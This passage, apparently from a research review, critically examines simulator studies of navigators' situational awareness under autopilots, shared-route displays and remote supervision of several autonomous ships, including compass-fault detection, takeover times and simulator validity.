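| 2 | Where is your ship, and how much water is under the keel? | No significant fall (p = 0.238) | Fall (p = 0.044) |
| 3 | How far is the next waypoint, and how will you change course there? | Fall (p = 0.0001) | Fall (p = 0.048) |
| All | All six | Fall (p = 0.0008) | Fall (p = 0.019) |

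These p-values are one-sided because the researchers tested only whether awareness fell. The more usual two-sided values are twice as large. With those values, the autopilot's effects on level 3 and on the total remain clear, but the effects of workload on levels 2 and 3 are no longer significant.

Awareness was lowest among busy students using the autopilot. The researchers found no sign that the autopilot helped busy students most, even though it took over part of their work. With only eight students in each workload group, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

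Müller-Plath and colleagues conclude that automation harmed projection most, whereas analyses of accident reports mostly identify failures of perception. But their questions about projection (level 3) concerned the ship's own route. Students who were steering would soon need to know the distance to the waypoint and the next course, which students on autopilot didn't need. Both groups could get the answers from the tablet until the simulation froze, so the questions may have tested how recently they had looked at it. Students were not asked where another ship would be in five minutes, which is the kind of projection that helps prevent collisions. The experiment is good evidence that people stop following details that automation handles, but it doesn't show that they become worse at foreseeing what traffic will do.

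At level 1, students on autopilot were worse at reporting how many ships were within half a nautical mile, although the tablet marked those ships in bright red. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the one-sided p-value was 0.029 and this was one of six questions that the researchers tested separately.

At each freeze, the researchers also asked which buildings and other structures were visible on the coast ahead. This was a control question with no direct bearing on navigation, and students answered it better when using the autopilot. The researchers had made no prediction about it and didn't test the difference for significance. If the difference is real, the autopilot freed the students' attention, but they turned it to the shore rather than to nearby ships.

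Müller-Plath and colleagues call this a pilot study and recommend repeating it with a larger sample of professional navigators. The participants were students who had only one training session before the test, and researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to professionals.

### A drifting compass

Losing track of the next waypoint may do no harm while the autopilot works. *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024) reports two doctoral experiments at Newcastle University on what happens when the autopilot goes wrong. Cadets and officers each kept watch alone in a bridge simulator, with paperwork to complete while an autopilot steered.

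The first experiment had 50 participants and three 20-minute exercises. In one exercise, the rudder moved 7.5 degrees off centre and turned the ship. In another, the gyrocompass, which supplies the autopilot with the ship's heading, drifted 3 degrees a minute. The autopilot followed the false heading, so the ship slowly turned while the main heading display and the radar still showed the ordered course. The third had a series of fire alarm tests and no navigational fault.

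The second experiment had 60 participants, all with at least 12 months at sea. They had 30 minutes, and the gyrocompass drifted by only 1 degree a minute. If participants did nothing about a fault, an alarm eventually sounded because the ship was off course.

| | Rudder fault (50 people) | Fast compass drift (same 50 people) | Slow compass drift (60 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from fault to alarm | 236 seconds | 414 seconds | 750 seconds |
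| Reacted before the alarm | 26 (52%) | 8 (16%) | 9 (15%) |
| Reacted only after the alarm | 19 (38%) | 7 (14%) | 9 (15%) |
| Never reacted | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) | 42 (70%) |

Chan interprets the difference between the first two columns as a difference between mechanical and automation faults and attributes the missed compass faults to complacency. Participants had other clues to the compass drift: the magnetic compass clicked as the ship turned, the clouds and the wake shifted, and a second gyrocompass showed the true heading.

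But the two faults also differed in how visible they were. When the rudder moved, the radar showed the ship turning, even though the turn indicator froze for seven minutes. When the gyrocompass drifted, the instruments an officer would normally check gave falsely reassuring readings.

Participants' responses to the alarm suggest that this mattered a great deal. Of the 24 people who had not yet reacted to the rudder fault, 19 (79%) did so once the alarm sounded. Only seven of 42 (17%) did so for the fast compass drift, and nine of 51 (18%) for the slow drift. Inattention alone can't easily explain the difference, because the alarm was there to attract attention. Many participants may have looked at the heading display, seen the correct course and concluded that the alarm was false. In the second experiment, other alarms had been sounding every five minutes, which probably made that conclusion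 easier to reach.

Chan's experiments show that cadets and officers often fail to detect an automation fault when the main displays agree with the automation. They don't show that automation made people less aware, because nobody steered by hand for comparison. A person steering by the same faulty gyrocompass could have gone off course in the same way.

### Experience, a five-minute video and finding the cause

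Experience helped navigators notice the compass drift, but not reliably. In the first experiment, most of those who missed it were cadets, though half of the second and third officers missed it too.

In the second experiment, 30 participants were qualified officers and 30 were not. Before the exercise, half of each group watched a five-minute video on situational awareness, complacency and the tendency to favour automation over one's own judgement. The other half watched a technical video about autopilots, electronic charts and radar. Fifteen of the 30 participants who saw the behavioural video recognised the fault, compared with three of the 30 who saw the technical one. A difference that large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.002, Fisher's exact test).

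The published percentages imply the following results for the four groups.

| | Behavioural video | Technical video |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officers | 10 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Unqualified participants | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

If these counts are right, 43% of the qualified officers and 17% of the others recognised the fault, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), the journal article on the same experiment, reports that the behavioural groups did better even when those with technical training were experienced seafarers. For unqualified participants, that claim rests on five successes against three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

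The behavioural video may have worked partly as a hint, because people who have just watched a warning about complacency can guess that the automation is about to fail. Participants also had to stay suspicious for only half an hour, and Chan didn't test whether the effect lasts for a four-hour watch or for months. Every participant had a fault to find, so the experiment couldn't show whether the video led people to distrust a working autopilot.

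Few participants found the cause of the drift. Six of 50 completed all the correct steps in the first experiment, and three of 60 did in the second. In the second experiment, Chan counted participants as successful if they reported the malfunction to the captain, and 18 did. Only eight switched the autopilot to the working gyrocompass. Calling the captain is a sensible response on a crewed ship, but someone still has to identify the faulty instrument.

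A questionnaire after the exercise illustrates how hard it is to measure awareness when an instrument is faulty. Participants answered questions about their own ship's speed and heading and the traffic around them. Those who had missed the fault scored slightly better than those who had found it, but the difference was not significant. Chan also reports that most participants knew their own ship's heading, which is odd because 42 of the 60 hadn't noticed that it was changing. The scoring may have treated the heading on the faulty display as correct, in which case participants could score a point by giving the wrong heading.

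People who missed the fault also expressed more trust in the automated systems they had trained with. Too much trust may have made them miss it, or finding it may have lowered the others' trust, since participants answered the questions about trust after the exercise.

### More breaches of the COLREGs with better information

Navigators may also know more about the traffic and still make decisions that break the rules. In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested a function that displays the next seven waypoints of another ship's planned route on the electronic chart. Another layer predicts where the two ships will meet if both follow their routes at their current speeds. The developers intended the function for long-range planning, not for avoiding collisions at close quarters.

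In the crossing described at the start, the westbound ship's shared route might show her turning south a mile before the two tracks cross. The officer on the give-way ship might then be tempted to hold course, expecting to pass her a mile apart. But the bearing is still steady, so the officer must give way early. If the westbound ship's officer decides to delay the turn, the display will be wrong until someone on that ship updates the route.

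Twenty-four experienced navigators used full-mission simulators at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and at Warsash in southern England. They sailed in groups of three, each in charge of a ship, through six scenarios of about half an hour. In each scenario, some groups had the function and others did not.

Every participant used the function when it was available. In 48 of the 71 questionnaires filled in after these runs, participants reported making a decision based on it, and in 68 they reported that it had improved their situational awareness. When asked at the end of the day, 17 of the 24 considered the information trustworthy most of the time or always, but 14 rated the risk of over-reliance as high or extremely high.

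| | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches in crossing scenarios | 2 | 8 |
| Breaches in meeting and overtaking scenarios | 0 | 3 |
| All breaches | 2 | 11 |
| Average distance when a ship took action | 3.6 nautical miles | 4.1 nautical miles |
| Average closest approach after the action | 0.9 nautical miles | 1.1 nautical miles |

Aylward and colleagues considered the data too few for statistical tests. If the function made no difference and each breach were independent, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would occur about 2% of the time. But the breaches were probably not independent, because one ship could make several manoeuvres in a run, and a strange turn by one navigator could lead the next ship to make one too. The table counts breaches rather than navigators, so a few of them may account for many of the 11.

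Novelty is a plausible rival explanation. Aylward and colleagues point out that people in simulators often explore what a new system can do, even when this worsens their performance. All participants had practised with the function, and some had used it in earlier trials, but none had relied on it for months at sea. If novelty caused the breaches, they should have become less frequent as the day went on. The researchers randomised the order of the scenarios but don't report breaches by time of day, so we can't tell whether this happened.

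The scenarios may also have made breaches more likely, because the researchers chose situations in which they thought shared routes might influence decisions. In one, set in the Dover Strait, the function could indicate that the ships would pass safely if everyone kept to their routes, although the researchers recognised that relying on this might break the COLREGs. The choice of scenarios can't explain the whole difference, because navigators without the function faced the same traffic, but breaches might be much rarer on an ordinary voyage. The published figures don't show how many of the eight breaches in crossings came from the Dover scenario.

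The way the researchers counted breaches is unlikely to have caused the increase. They counted an action only if the ships were within 3.5 nautical miles of each other and less than 12 minutes from their closest approach. Navigators with shared routes tended to act farther away, which should have excluded more of their actions from the count.

Radio agreements are harder to rule out as an explanation. The researchers counted an action as a breach even if the navigators had agreed on it by radio, and they recorded the radio traffic but didn't analyse it. Two officers who can see each other's routes may find it easier to arrange an unusual but safe passage. An officer who silently assumes that the other ship will follow its route is taking a much greater risk, but each case would count as one breach.

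The breaches therefore don't establish that the function made navigation less safe. No ships collided, and ships passed slightly farther apart with the function. Aylward's thesis reports that the project's own navigation expert did not think the breaches reduced safety. But in these runs all three navigators could see the shared routes. An officer on a ship without the function would have only the COLREGs to rely on, and might not understand why the other ship had failed to give way.

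In a later simulator study that extended this work, Aylward had 19 navigators try an aid that suggests collision-avoidance manoeuvres. They thought it could confirm or challenge their judgement, but warned that less experienced officers might become complacent. The study relied on interviews, so it can't show whether the extra breaches would recur.

### Following a bad decision

Neither the Newcastle nor the Chalmers experiment gave navigators a deliberately bad manoeuvre to reject. Pharmer and colleagues did, but they tested undergraduates. The Storfjorden experiment also did, but with only seven officers.

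An EU-funded fellowship in Espoo, Finland, is meant to add to this evidence. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, participants will first navigate by hand in a bridge simulator and then supervise an autonomous passage in which the system makes a deliberately flawed decision. Some will also be trained to calibrate their trust. The project will compare ships' officers with technically trained people from outside shipping, and aims to produce thresholds for overriding the system. CORDIS lists no results so far.

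The manual phase will provide a baseline that Chan's experiments lacked. But if everyone navigates by hand first, differences between the phases could also come from practice or tiredness. Testing only one flawed decision would make it hard to set a general threshold, since people may respond very differently to a late turn and an undetected boat.

### When awareness rose and when it fell

Awareness fell most clearly in the Berlin experiment, and the fall concerned information students needed only if they were steering. A heavy workload lowered awareness further, and the autopilot didn't make up for it. Automation may therefore help awareness least when a busy officer is most inclined to hand over the steering.

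The evidence that automation improves situational awareness is strongest where a system adds information rather than taking over a task. Van de Merwe's navigators understood the collision-avoidance system better when it displayed more of its reasoning. In the Chalmers study, the reported gains in awareness are weak evidence because participants rated themselves, but they also tended to act earlier, which suggests that shared routes helped them anticipate encounters. In the Berlin study, where the autopilot took over the steering, the only apparent gain was in noticing buildings on the shore.

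Whether people notice a fault seems to depend heavily on where the evidence appears. Most participants in Newcastle caught a fault that was visible on their usual instruments, but most missed one that was hidden on them, even after an alarm. An experiment could separate the effect of the display from that of automation by giving the same compass fault to people who steer by hand and people who use an autopilot, with the true heading on the main display for half of each group. If autopilot users still missed the fault more often than hand steerers when the true heading was on the main display, the out-of-the-loop problem would be the likelier cause.

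## Supervising several ships from shore

Most of the navigators in Newcastle missed the compass fault, though each had only one ship to watch. Many plans for autonomous shipping assign several ships to one operator ashore. Erik Veitch's doctoral thesis, *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023), describes "remote captains" who monitor multiple ships at once and take control when needed. Such an operator can't follow every ship continuously, and so depends on alarms or on looking at the right ship at the right time.

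### Six ships in an hour

Researchers on MUNIN, an EU project on unmanned cargo ships, proposed that one operator could watch six ships on ocean voyages. Zhang and colleagues say the operator would spend about 10 minutes on each ship every hour, in open sea with little traffic. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, describes a routine of 5 minutes on each ship followed by 30 minutes of passively watching all six. He points out that MUNIN's report doesn't explain how the researchers chose or tested the figure of six ships.

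Both routines fit into an hour, but they leave long gaps between close looks at each ship: 50 minutes if the operator spends 10 minutes on each. Suppose a risk of collision develops at a random moment and leaves 20 minutes to act, as in the crossing described at the start. The operator's scheduled look at that ship would overlap those 20 minutes only half the time ((10 + 20) ÷ 60), and the operator would need an alarm the rest of the time.

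Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, tested a prototype of the control room with four master mariners and a ship's engineer. The operator's desk had a dashboard for each of six ships, and each dashboard had nine panels, each with a green, yellow or red flag, for a total of 54 flags. Over two days the participants worked through five scenarios: two engine faults, heavy weather, another ship that broke the COLREGs, and an approach to port. The mariners took turns as operator and as the captain the operator could call for help.

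Alarms often came late or not at all, and one operator missed an alarm while busy with several tasks. "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it," a participant said. In the collision scenario, the operator tried to solve the problem alone and called the captain late. The captain, who knew the least about the situation, then had to make the final decision.

### Without the feel of the ship

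Participants also missed what mariners call ship sense, the feeling for a vessel that comes partly from its movement and sounds. An officer on the bridge notices when the ship starts to slam into the waves or the engine sounds different, without looking at an instrument. An operator ashore gets the same information only if a sensor detects it, the ship transmits it and the operator looks at the right screen. One participant said, "here we don't feel the wave, the sound of the engines", and asked for cameras and audio from the ship.

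This loss could affect all three levels of situational awareness. The operator perceives less, has fewer ways to check whether an alarm is correct, and gets less warning that conditions are worsening. Another participant described having no sense of urgency because things happened so fast.

Researchers have since tried to restore some of these cues. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes Prometheus, a workstation that a team at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) developed over seven rounds of design to make operators feel connected to the vessel. Feeling present may help, but an operator who does could still overlook a fishing boat.

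The MUNIN trials are better evidence about the control room they tested than about the effect of supervising six ships. Some of the software was unfinished, participants had about two hours to learn the system, and nobody repeated the scenarios with a single ship. The late alarms, for instance, came from badly chosen thresholds and might have caused trouble with one ship too.

### One, three or six ships

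Arholm extended this work at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, using a control room inspired by MUNIN's to compare different numbers of ships. Thirteen men, from maritime students to working mariners, each watched one, three or six ships during four half-hour sessions. Three of the sessions contained an incident, such as a rudder failure. Arholm left out audible alarms so that participants would not rely on them.

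| Ships | Participants | Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | Self-rated workload | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 (4 for reaction time) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

Participants felt less aware and under a heavier workload when they supervised more ships, although in pairwise comparisons only the difference between one ship and six was statistically significant. Most of the change came between one ship and three. Reaction times didn't differ significantly (p = 0.434), and the group with three ships was the fastest, but with four people per group these results are very weak evidence.

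The awareness ratings also call for caution. They were almost perfectly correlated with the workload ratings (0.94), so participants may have been reporting a single feeling of being busy. Those who felt more aware believed they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly farther from other ships. Arholm didn't use SAGAT because earlier studies at MARIN had found it too intrusive, so the ratings can't be checked against factual answers.

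Research on road vehicles hasn't settled on a number either. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, largely because most studies mixed watching vehicles with intervening. The distinction also applies to ships. Six quiet ships may be easy to watch, but an operator who has to steer one has little attention left for the other five.

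### Thirty-two people and a canal ferry

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) went further by measuring how people intervened. The 32 participants supervised simulated copies of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. Half were licensed navigators and half regularly played video games. Each participant first had to respond to a handover by the automation and then had to take over on their own initiative.

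*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) examines the experiment's collision scenario. The 8.4-metre ferry detects a boat 40 metres away and stops to let it pass. Stopping puts the ferry in the path of a second boat, which will hit it in 20 or 60 seconds unless the operator takes control and steers clear with a joystick.

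The table compares the published findings with those in a 2023 preprint of the main article. Cheng and colleagues use different names for some of the factors.

| Factor | Levels | 2023 preprint | Veitch and colleagues, 2024 | Cheng and colleagues, collision scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Navigators or gamers | Mattered in combination with number of ferries and decision support, favouring gamers | Neither group better | No significant effect |
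| Monitoring time | 5 or 30 minutes | Mattered in combination with time available | More boredom, minor effects on performance | Mattered only in combination with time available |
| Number of ferries | 1 or 3 | Direct effect | Worse with 3 | Second-largest effect on takeover |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Direct effect | Worse with 20 seconds | Largest effect on takeover |
| Decision support | Present or absent | Direct effect | Worse without it | Third-largest effect on takeover |

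In ten sessions, the second boat hit the ferry before the participant took control. If each participant met the scenario once, 31% acted too late and the other 22 took control in time. Three of those 22 (14%) still had a collision, so noticing the danger and deciding to act were evidently harder than steering.

Available time had a large effect partly because Cheng and colleagues classed a takeover as untimely if it took longer than the time available. Someone who takes 30 seconds to react therefore fails with a 20-second limit and succeeds with a 60-second one, even though their performance is the same. The effect can help designers decide how early a warning should come, but it doesn't show that time pressure made people think or steer worse.

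The effect of supervising three ferries is harder to interpret because participants with three ferries had fifteen other boats to monitor, while those with one had fewer than ten. Some of the decline may come from the heavier traffic, which would also make a single ferry harder to supervise.

The size of that decline is uncertain too. In Cheng and colleagues' Bayesian network, the chance of failing to take over in time was 31% with three ferries and heavy traffic. The rate across all participants was also 31%, so if half of them had three ferries, collisions before takeover were about as common with one ferry as with three. Cheng and colleagues did find that the number of ferries significantly affected how long participants took, so the extra ferries may have slowed people down without causing more of them to take over too late.

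"Decision support" here also seems to mean an alert rather than a proposed manoeuvre. Cheng and colleagues describe the corresponding factor as a message prompting the operator to take control when the ferry meets more than one boat. If so, the result is good evidence that an alert helps, which is unsurprising, but little evidence about whether suggested manoeuvres do. The message also makes handovers harder to distinguish from takeovers, because participants who received it didn't have to detect the problem unaided.

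### One person for each combination

Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations. Veitch (2023) published the raw data separately, and the description of that data lists 32 trials, one for each participant. If the researchers used every combination, only one person experienced each. For example, only one gamer would have watched three ferries for 30 minutes and then had 20 seconds to act without decision support.

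This weakens the study less than it seems to, because every participant contributes to every comparison. To estimate the effect of available time, for example, the researchers can compare all 16 people who had 20 seconds with all 16 who had 60, since the other factors are balanced across the two groups.

Each participant had a different combination of conditions, so researchers cannot directly measure how much two people in identical conditions would differ. This makes it hard to separate real effects from differences between people. Researchers usually assume that there are no interactions among three or more factors, and treat any variation that appears to come from such interactions as chance.

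That leaves five single factors and ten pairs to test. If none had an effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 54% for each measure of performance (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The findings on number of ferries, time and decision support are more credible than the rest because they concern single factors, make sense and appear in both versions of the article. The findings on pairs of factors need to be repeated with new participants.

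Another problem is that the handover always came first, so every participant reached the takeover knowing that the automation could fail and having just practised taking control. That probably made them more alert than an operator whose ships had run smoothly for weeks. Because the order was fixed, a difference in performance between the two events could also come from practice or tiredness as easily as from the absence of an alarm.

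A small Japanese study suggests that a first failure does change how people monitor a ship. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues had three people supervise a simulated 16.5-metre ship whose remote system broke down twice. Having lost the view ahead, they had learned the value of knowing where the ship was, and they spent a larger share of their time looking at the chart in the second event than in the first. The share rose from 34% to 52% for one person, from 3% to 12% for another and from 15% to 22% for the third.

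Kawashima and colleagues used what they called a modified SAGAT. They stopped the simulation at planned moments and asked the three participants what information they wanted and what they intended to do. They did not score the answers against the facts, so the study shows what the participants considered important but not how aware they were.

### Whether gamers make good operators

The preprint and the published article describe the same 32 people but give different impressions of their skill. A company that read only the preprint might conclude that gamers make better recruits for a busy control room. The article's summary does not mention an advantage for gamers and says that both groups had skills that carried over to the task.

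The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because gamers could do better with three ferries and navigators with one, leaving no difference overall. But that comparison has only eight people per group, or four if it also accounts for decision support, so the result is fragile and a poor basis for recruitment.

The lack of an overall difference is also weak evidence. With 16 people in each group, a study will usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which can still be large in practice. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to be navigators or gamers, so the groups may have differed in age and in many other ways.

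The task probably suited gamers. The ferry moved at 3 knots, responded to a joystick and had to avoid small boats in a canal. Eleven of the 16 navigators held the highest class of Norwegian certificate, which covers ships of any size, but they had little chance to use their knowledge of how to judge an encounter 20 minutes ahead or how a loaded bulk carrier turns.

### Half an hour and an eight-hour watch

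The Trondheim experiment's longer monitoring period was 30 minutes, one-sixteenth of an eight-hour watch. Cheng and colleagues chose periods of 5 and 30 minutes because psychological research suggests that people stay vigilant for the first 5 minutes and probably lose vigilance after 20 to 30. Arholm cites a 1950 experiment by Mackworth in which people watched a clock for skipped seconds, and their performance fell sharply after about half an hour. The Trondheim experiment therefore stopped at about the point where the worst effects might begin.

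The small effect of monitoring time shows that half an hour of watching ferries did little harm to the performance of people who knew they were in an experiment. It doesn't show how an operator would perform in the fifth hour of a night watch, when they may be tired as well as bored. Performance might keep falling, level off after the first hour, or vary with meals, conversation and the time of day. To avoid night work, the MUNIN researchers suggested a chain of control centres around the world, so that operators would work only in daylight.

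Emergencies in the Trondheim study, like the bad plans in Storfjorden, were far more common than they would be in service. Every participant had two in one session.

### Where operators look when one ship is in trouble

Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, recorded the gaze of eight experienced navigators as they watched three autonomous cargo ships cross the Oslo fjord for about 12 minutes. The screens showed maps of the whole area and video from each ship. Everything was prerecorded, so participants could say they would take control but couldn't actually take it.

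Five of the six people with usable recordings spent 60% to 90% of the time looking at the maps. The sixth slightly preferred the video. A map suits supervising several ships because the operator can see them all at once.

This changed when a leisure boat came onto a collision course with one of the ships. All four people with usable data for this part of the run began to look at the video more. According to the scenario description, the boat was visible on the map but not from the ship's camera, so they may have been searching the video for a boat it didn't show. An officer on a bridge would naturally look out of the window to confirm what the radar showed, and these navigators seem to have kept the habit.

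Most participants also looked mainly at the small area around the two vessels. This is reasonable for the ship in danger, but it leaves the other two unwatched. About a minute later in the same scenario, another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. Høstmark and colleagues recommend more research on tunnel vision in people supervising several ships. Their study can't show how much the extra ships contributed to this narrowing of attention, because no participant supervised just one.

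### Estimated and measured times to take control

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel and colleagues asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge of an ordinary ship. A captain called this way is a little like a remote operator, because the ship has been running without his attention and he has to understand the problem quickly. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions.

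Simulator times are much shorter.

| Evidence | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First experiments on automated inland vessels | Taking control in simplified scenarios | More than 20 seconds |
| Arholm's experiment | Reacting to an incident | 25 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the group |
| Captains' estimates, emergencies | Reaching the bridge and understanding the situation | 2.9 minutes on average, up to 10 minutes |
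| Captains' estimates, routine calls | The same | 6.1 minutes on average, up to 30 minutes |

The first row comes from Shyshova and colleagues (2024), which *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites. The table omits times for Trondheim because 20 and 60 seconds were limits the researchers set, not the times people needed.

Walking to the bridge accounts for some of the gap, and an operator already at the controls would save that time. But Cheng and colleagues also stopped timing earlier, when the participant switched to manual control, which a person can do before understanding what is wrong. The captains estimated how long it took to be ready to decide, so subtracting a guess for the walk wouldn't make the two figures comparable.

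The captains' answers have their own weaknesses. The captains relied on memory, sometimes of events years earlier, and their estimates were unrelated to how experienced they were. A captain who handled an emergency well may also remember it as quicker than it was.

Warning times should not be based on averages, because operators who are slower than average would get too little time. Nine of the 47 captains said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency, during which a ship travelling at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

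Being called early seems to have mattered more to the captains than responding quickly. They had an average of 10.3 minutes available in their most recent emergency and 8.1 in their most stressful one, but took just over 3 minutes to respond in both. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 captains judged the watch officer's handover effective, while only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An operator who takes over an uncrewed ship will have only the alarms and displays.

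### Two ships that need help at once

The time an intervention takes also limits how many ships one person can supervise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each ship needs help at random times, on average once every 10 hours, and that each intervention lasts 15 minutes. An operator with three ships would have about 30 interventions in 100 hours, and a second ship would need help during one or two of them. With six ships there would be about 60 interventions, and a second ship would need help during about seven. Doubling the number of ships makes these overlaps nearly five times as common.

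Overlaps could be more frequent in practice, because a storm or a lost data link can affect several ships at once. Faster interventions would reduce them, as would automation that can safely hold a ship in place until the operator is free. *Foundation models on the bridge* proposes a system that gives the operator time in roughly this way, but its developers tested it on only one vessel. They also knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions, although some control centres are already operating.

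A colleague could take over the second ship, and the MUNIN control room had a supervisor to arrange this. But like the MUNIN captain, the colleague would start with a ship already in trouble and not know how it got there.

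## Whether simulator results hold outside the simulator

The people who took control too late in the Trondheim experiment were supervising simulated ferries. Whether operators in a real remote operation centre would do as badly depends on how closely behaviour in a simulator matches behaviour at work. Few researchers have checked this for ships. Studies of drivers, nuclear plant operators and railway signallers provide some further evidence, but those jobs differ in important ways from supervising ships remotely.

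### The direction and the size of an effect

Suppose a new display helps officers notice a ship on a collision course 5 seconds sooner in a simulator but only 2 seconds sooner at sea. The simulator has relative validity for this effect because the direction is the same in both settings, but it lacks absolute validity because the size differs. At 12 knots a ship covers about 31 metres in 5 seconds and 12 metres in 2, so an estimate based on the simulator would be more than twice the extra room officers would get at sea.

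Relative validity may be enough to justify installing a cheap display, but it isn't always enough to choose between two. Two displays might both save time in the simulator and at sea, but the one that saves more in the simulator might save less at sea. The simulator would then correctly show that both displays help but rank them in the wrong order.

A simulator study can also correctly measure how much time a display saves but be wrong about how long officers take to respond. For example, officers might take 30 seconds without the display and 28 with it in the simulator, but 50 and 48 at sea. The display saves 2 seconds in both places, but an alarm timed using the simulator results would give officers at sea about 20 seconds too little.

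Validity therefore has to be judged for each measurement, not for a simulator as a whole. Van de Merwe and colleagues' 2024 finding that transparency raises awareness is useful even if only its direction is right. In Cheng and colleagues' 2024 analysis, 31% of participants acted too late, but planning staffing around that figure would require absolute validity.

### The same task on a ship and in a simulator

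To test either kind of validity, researchers need people to do the same task in the simulator and outside it. A search found only two such comparisons in ship navigation, and neither involved an autonomous ship.

*Comparative study of the Skjold-class bridge- and simulator navigation training* (Hareide and Ostnes, 2016) recorded where navigators looked aboard a Norwegian naval corvette and in a simulator with an exact replica of its bridge. *Understanding the Eye of the Navigator* (Hareide, Ostnes and Mjelde) describes the set-up in more detail. The corvette is 50 metres long and can reach 60 knots. Four experienced navigators wore eye-tracking glasses for 16 runs, typically about 10 minutes long. They looked out of the windows 59.7% of the time at sea and 56.4% of the time in the simulator.

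These figures are close, but a sample of four people is too small to show that they are the same. Hareide and colleagues don't report how much the gap between a navigator's two percentages varied from person to person. If the standard deviation were 5 points (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from about 5 points higher in the simulator to 11 points higher on the ship.

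The simulated and real passages were also in different parts of Norway, because the simulator had no database for the waters where the corvette was operating. The researchers judged the two areas similar enough to demand the same skills. But navigators probably look outside more in a narrow channel than in a wide one, so a difference between the waters could have hidden an effect of the simulator or been mistaken for one.

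Hareide and Ostnes conclude that training in the simulator produces the same outcome as training on the ship. This seems too strong, because eye tracking shows where people look, not what they learn. To support the claim, researchers could train one group in each setting and compare them at sea. Hareide and Ostnes also found signs that the simulated passage took more mental effort, so spending a similar share of time looking outside doesn't guarantee a similar workload.

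The second comparison suggests the opposite about workload. Korean researchers recorded heart rates during passages of about 30 minutes into and out of the port of Busan, aboard a ship and in a simulator. Heart rates were higher on the ship, reportedly by about 10% for the captain when leaving port and 19% when entering, and by 2% and 11% for the officer. The researchers interpreted this as a higher workload, but a captain bringing a real ship into port may just be more anxious. Both results could be right if a simulator takes more concentration while a real ship causes more stress.

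The corvette study's finding about a badly placed button is more convincing. At every change of course, navigators had to hold the button down for two seconds to reset a distance counter. It sat among five identical buttons, so they had to look away from the window to find it just as the ship was turning. The replica bridge has the same instrument in the same place, so a designer could reasonably use the simulator to test a better position. Findings of this kind probably transfer more reliably than findings about vigilance, because a simulator can reproduce a button more exactly than it can reproduce a long night watch.

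Hareide's doctoral thesis, *The use of Eye Tracking Technology in Maritime High-Speed Craft Navigation*, extends the work and stresses that eye-tracking data need support from other evidence, such as qualitative data.

### Simulated and real driving

Researchers have tested driving simulators much more often. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (2019) found 44 studies that directly compared simulated with real driving. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them and produced invalid results in about a third.

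Wynne and colleagues also looked at whether more realistic simulators gave more valid results, and found no straightforward relationship. For ships, this means that working instruments and a wide view are not enough reason to trust a full-mission simulator's results. A desktop simulator may be good enough for studying how people read a planned track, while an exact replica of a bridge may still give a wrong estimate of how often officers look up from their paperwork.

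These proportions can't be applied directly to ships, because studies that validate driving simulators mostly measure speed and lane position, which depend on how people steer and how the simulated car responds. The supervisor of an autonomous ship mostly watches, and a simulator could reproduce steering well and vigilance badly, or the reverse.

Research on partly automated cars also offers no simple rule for how automation affects attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. For example, some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the automation was on, and others did not.

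### A dispute over automation and awareness

In a 2023 study by Müller-Plath and colleagues, students lost track of some information when an autopilot steered for them. Researchers disagree about whether the same happens to professionals in realistic conditions. One side defends the "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. On this view, a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails, because people have lost awareness of the situation.

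Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Three of the four, led by Onnasch, had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A value of +1 means that every step up in automation raised the outcome, and −1 that every step up lowered it.

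| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

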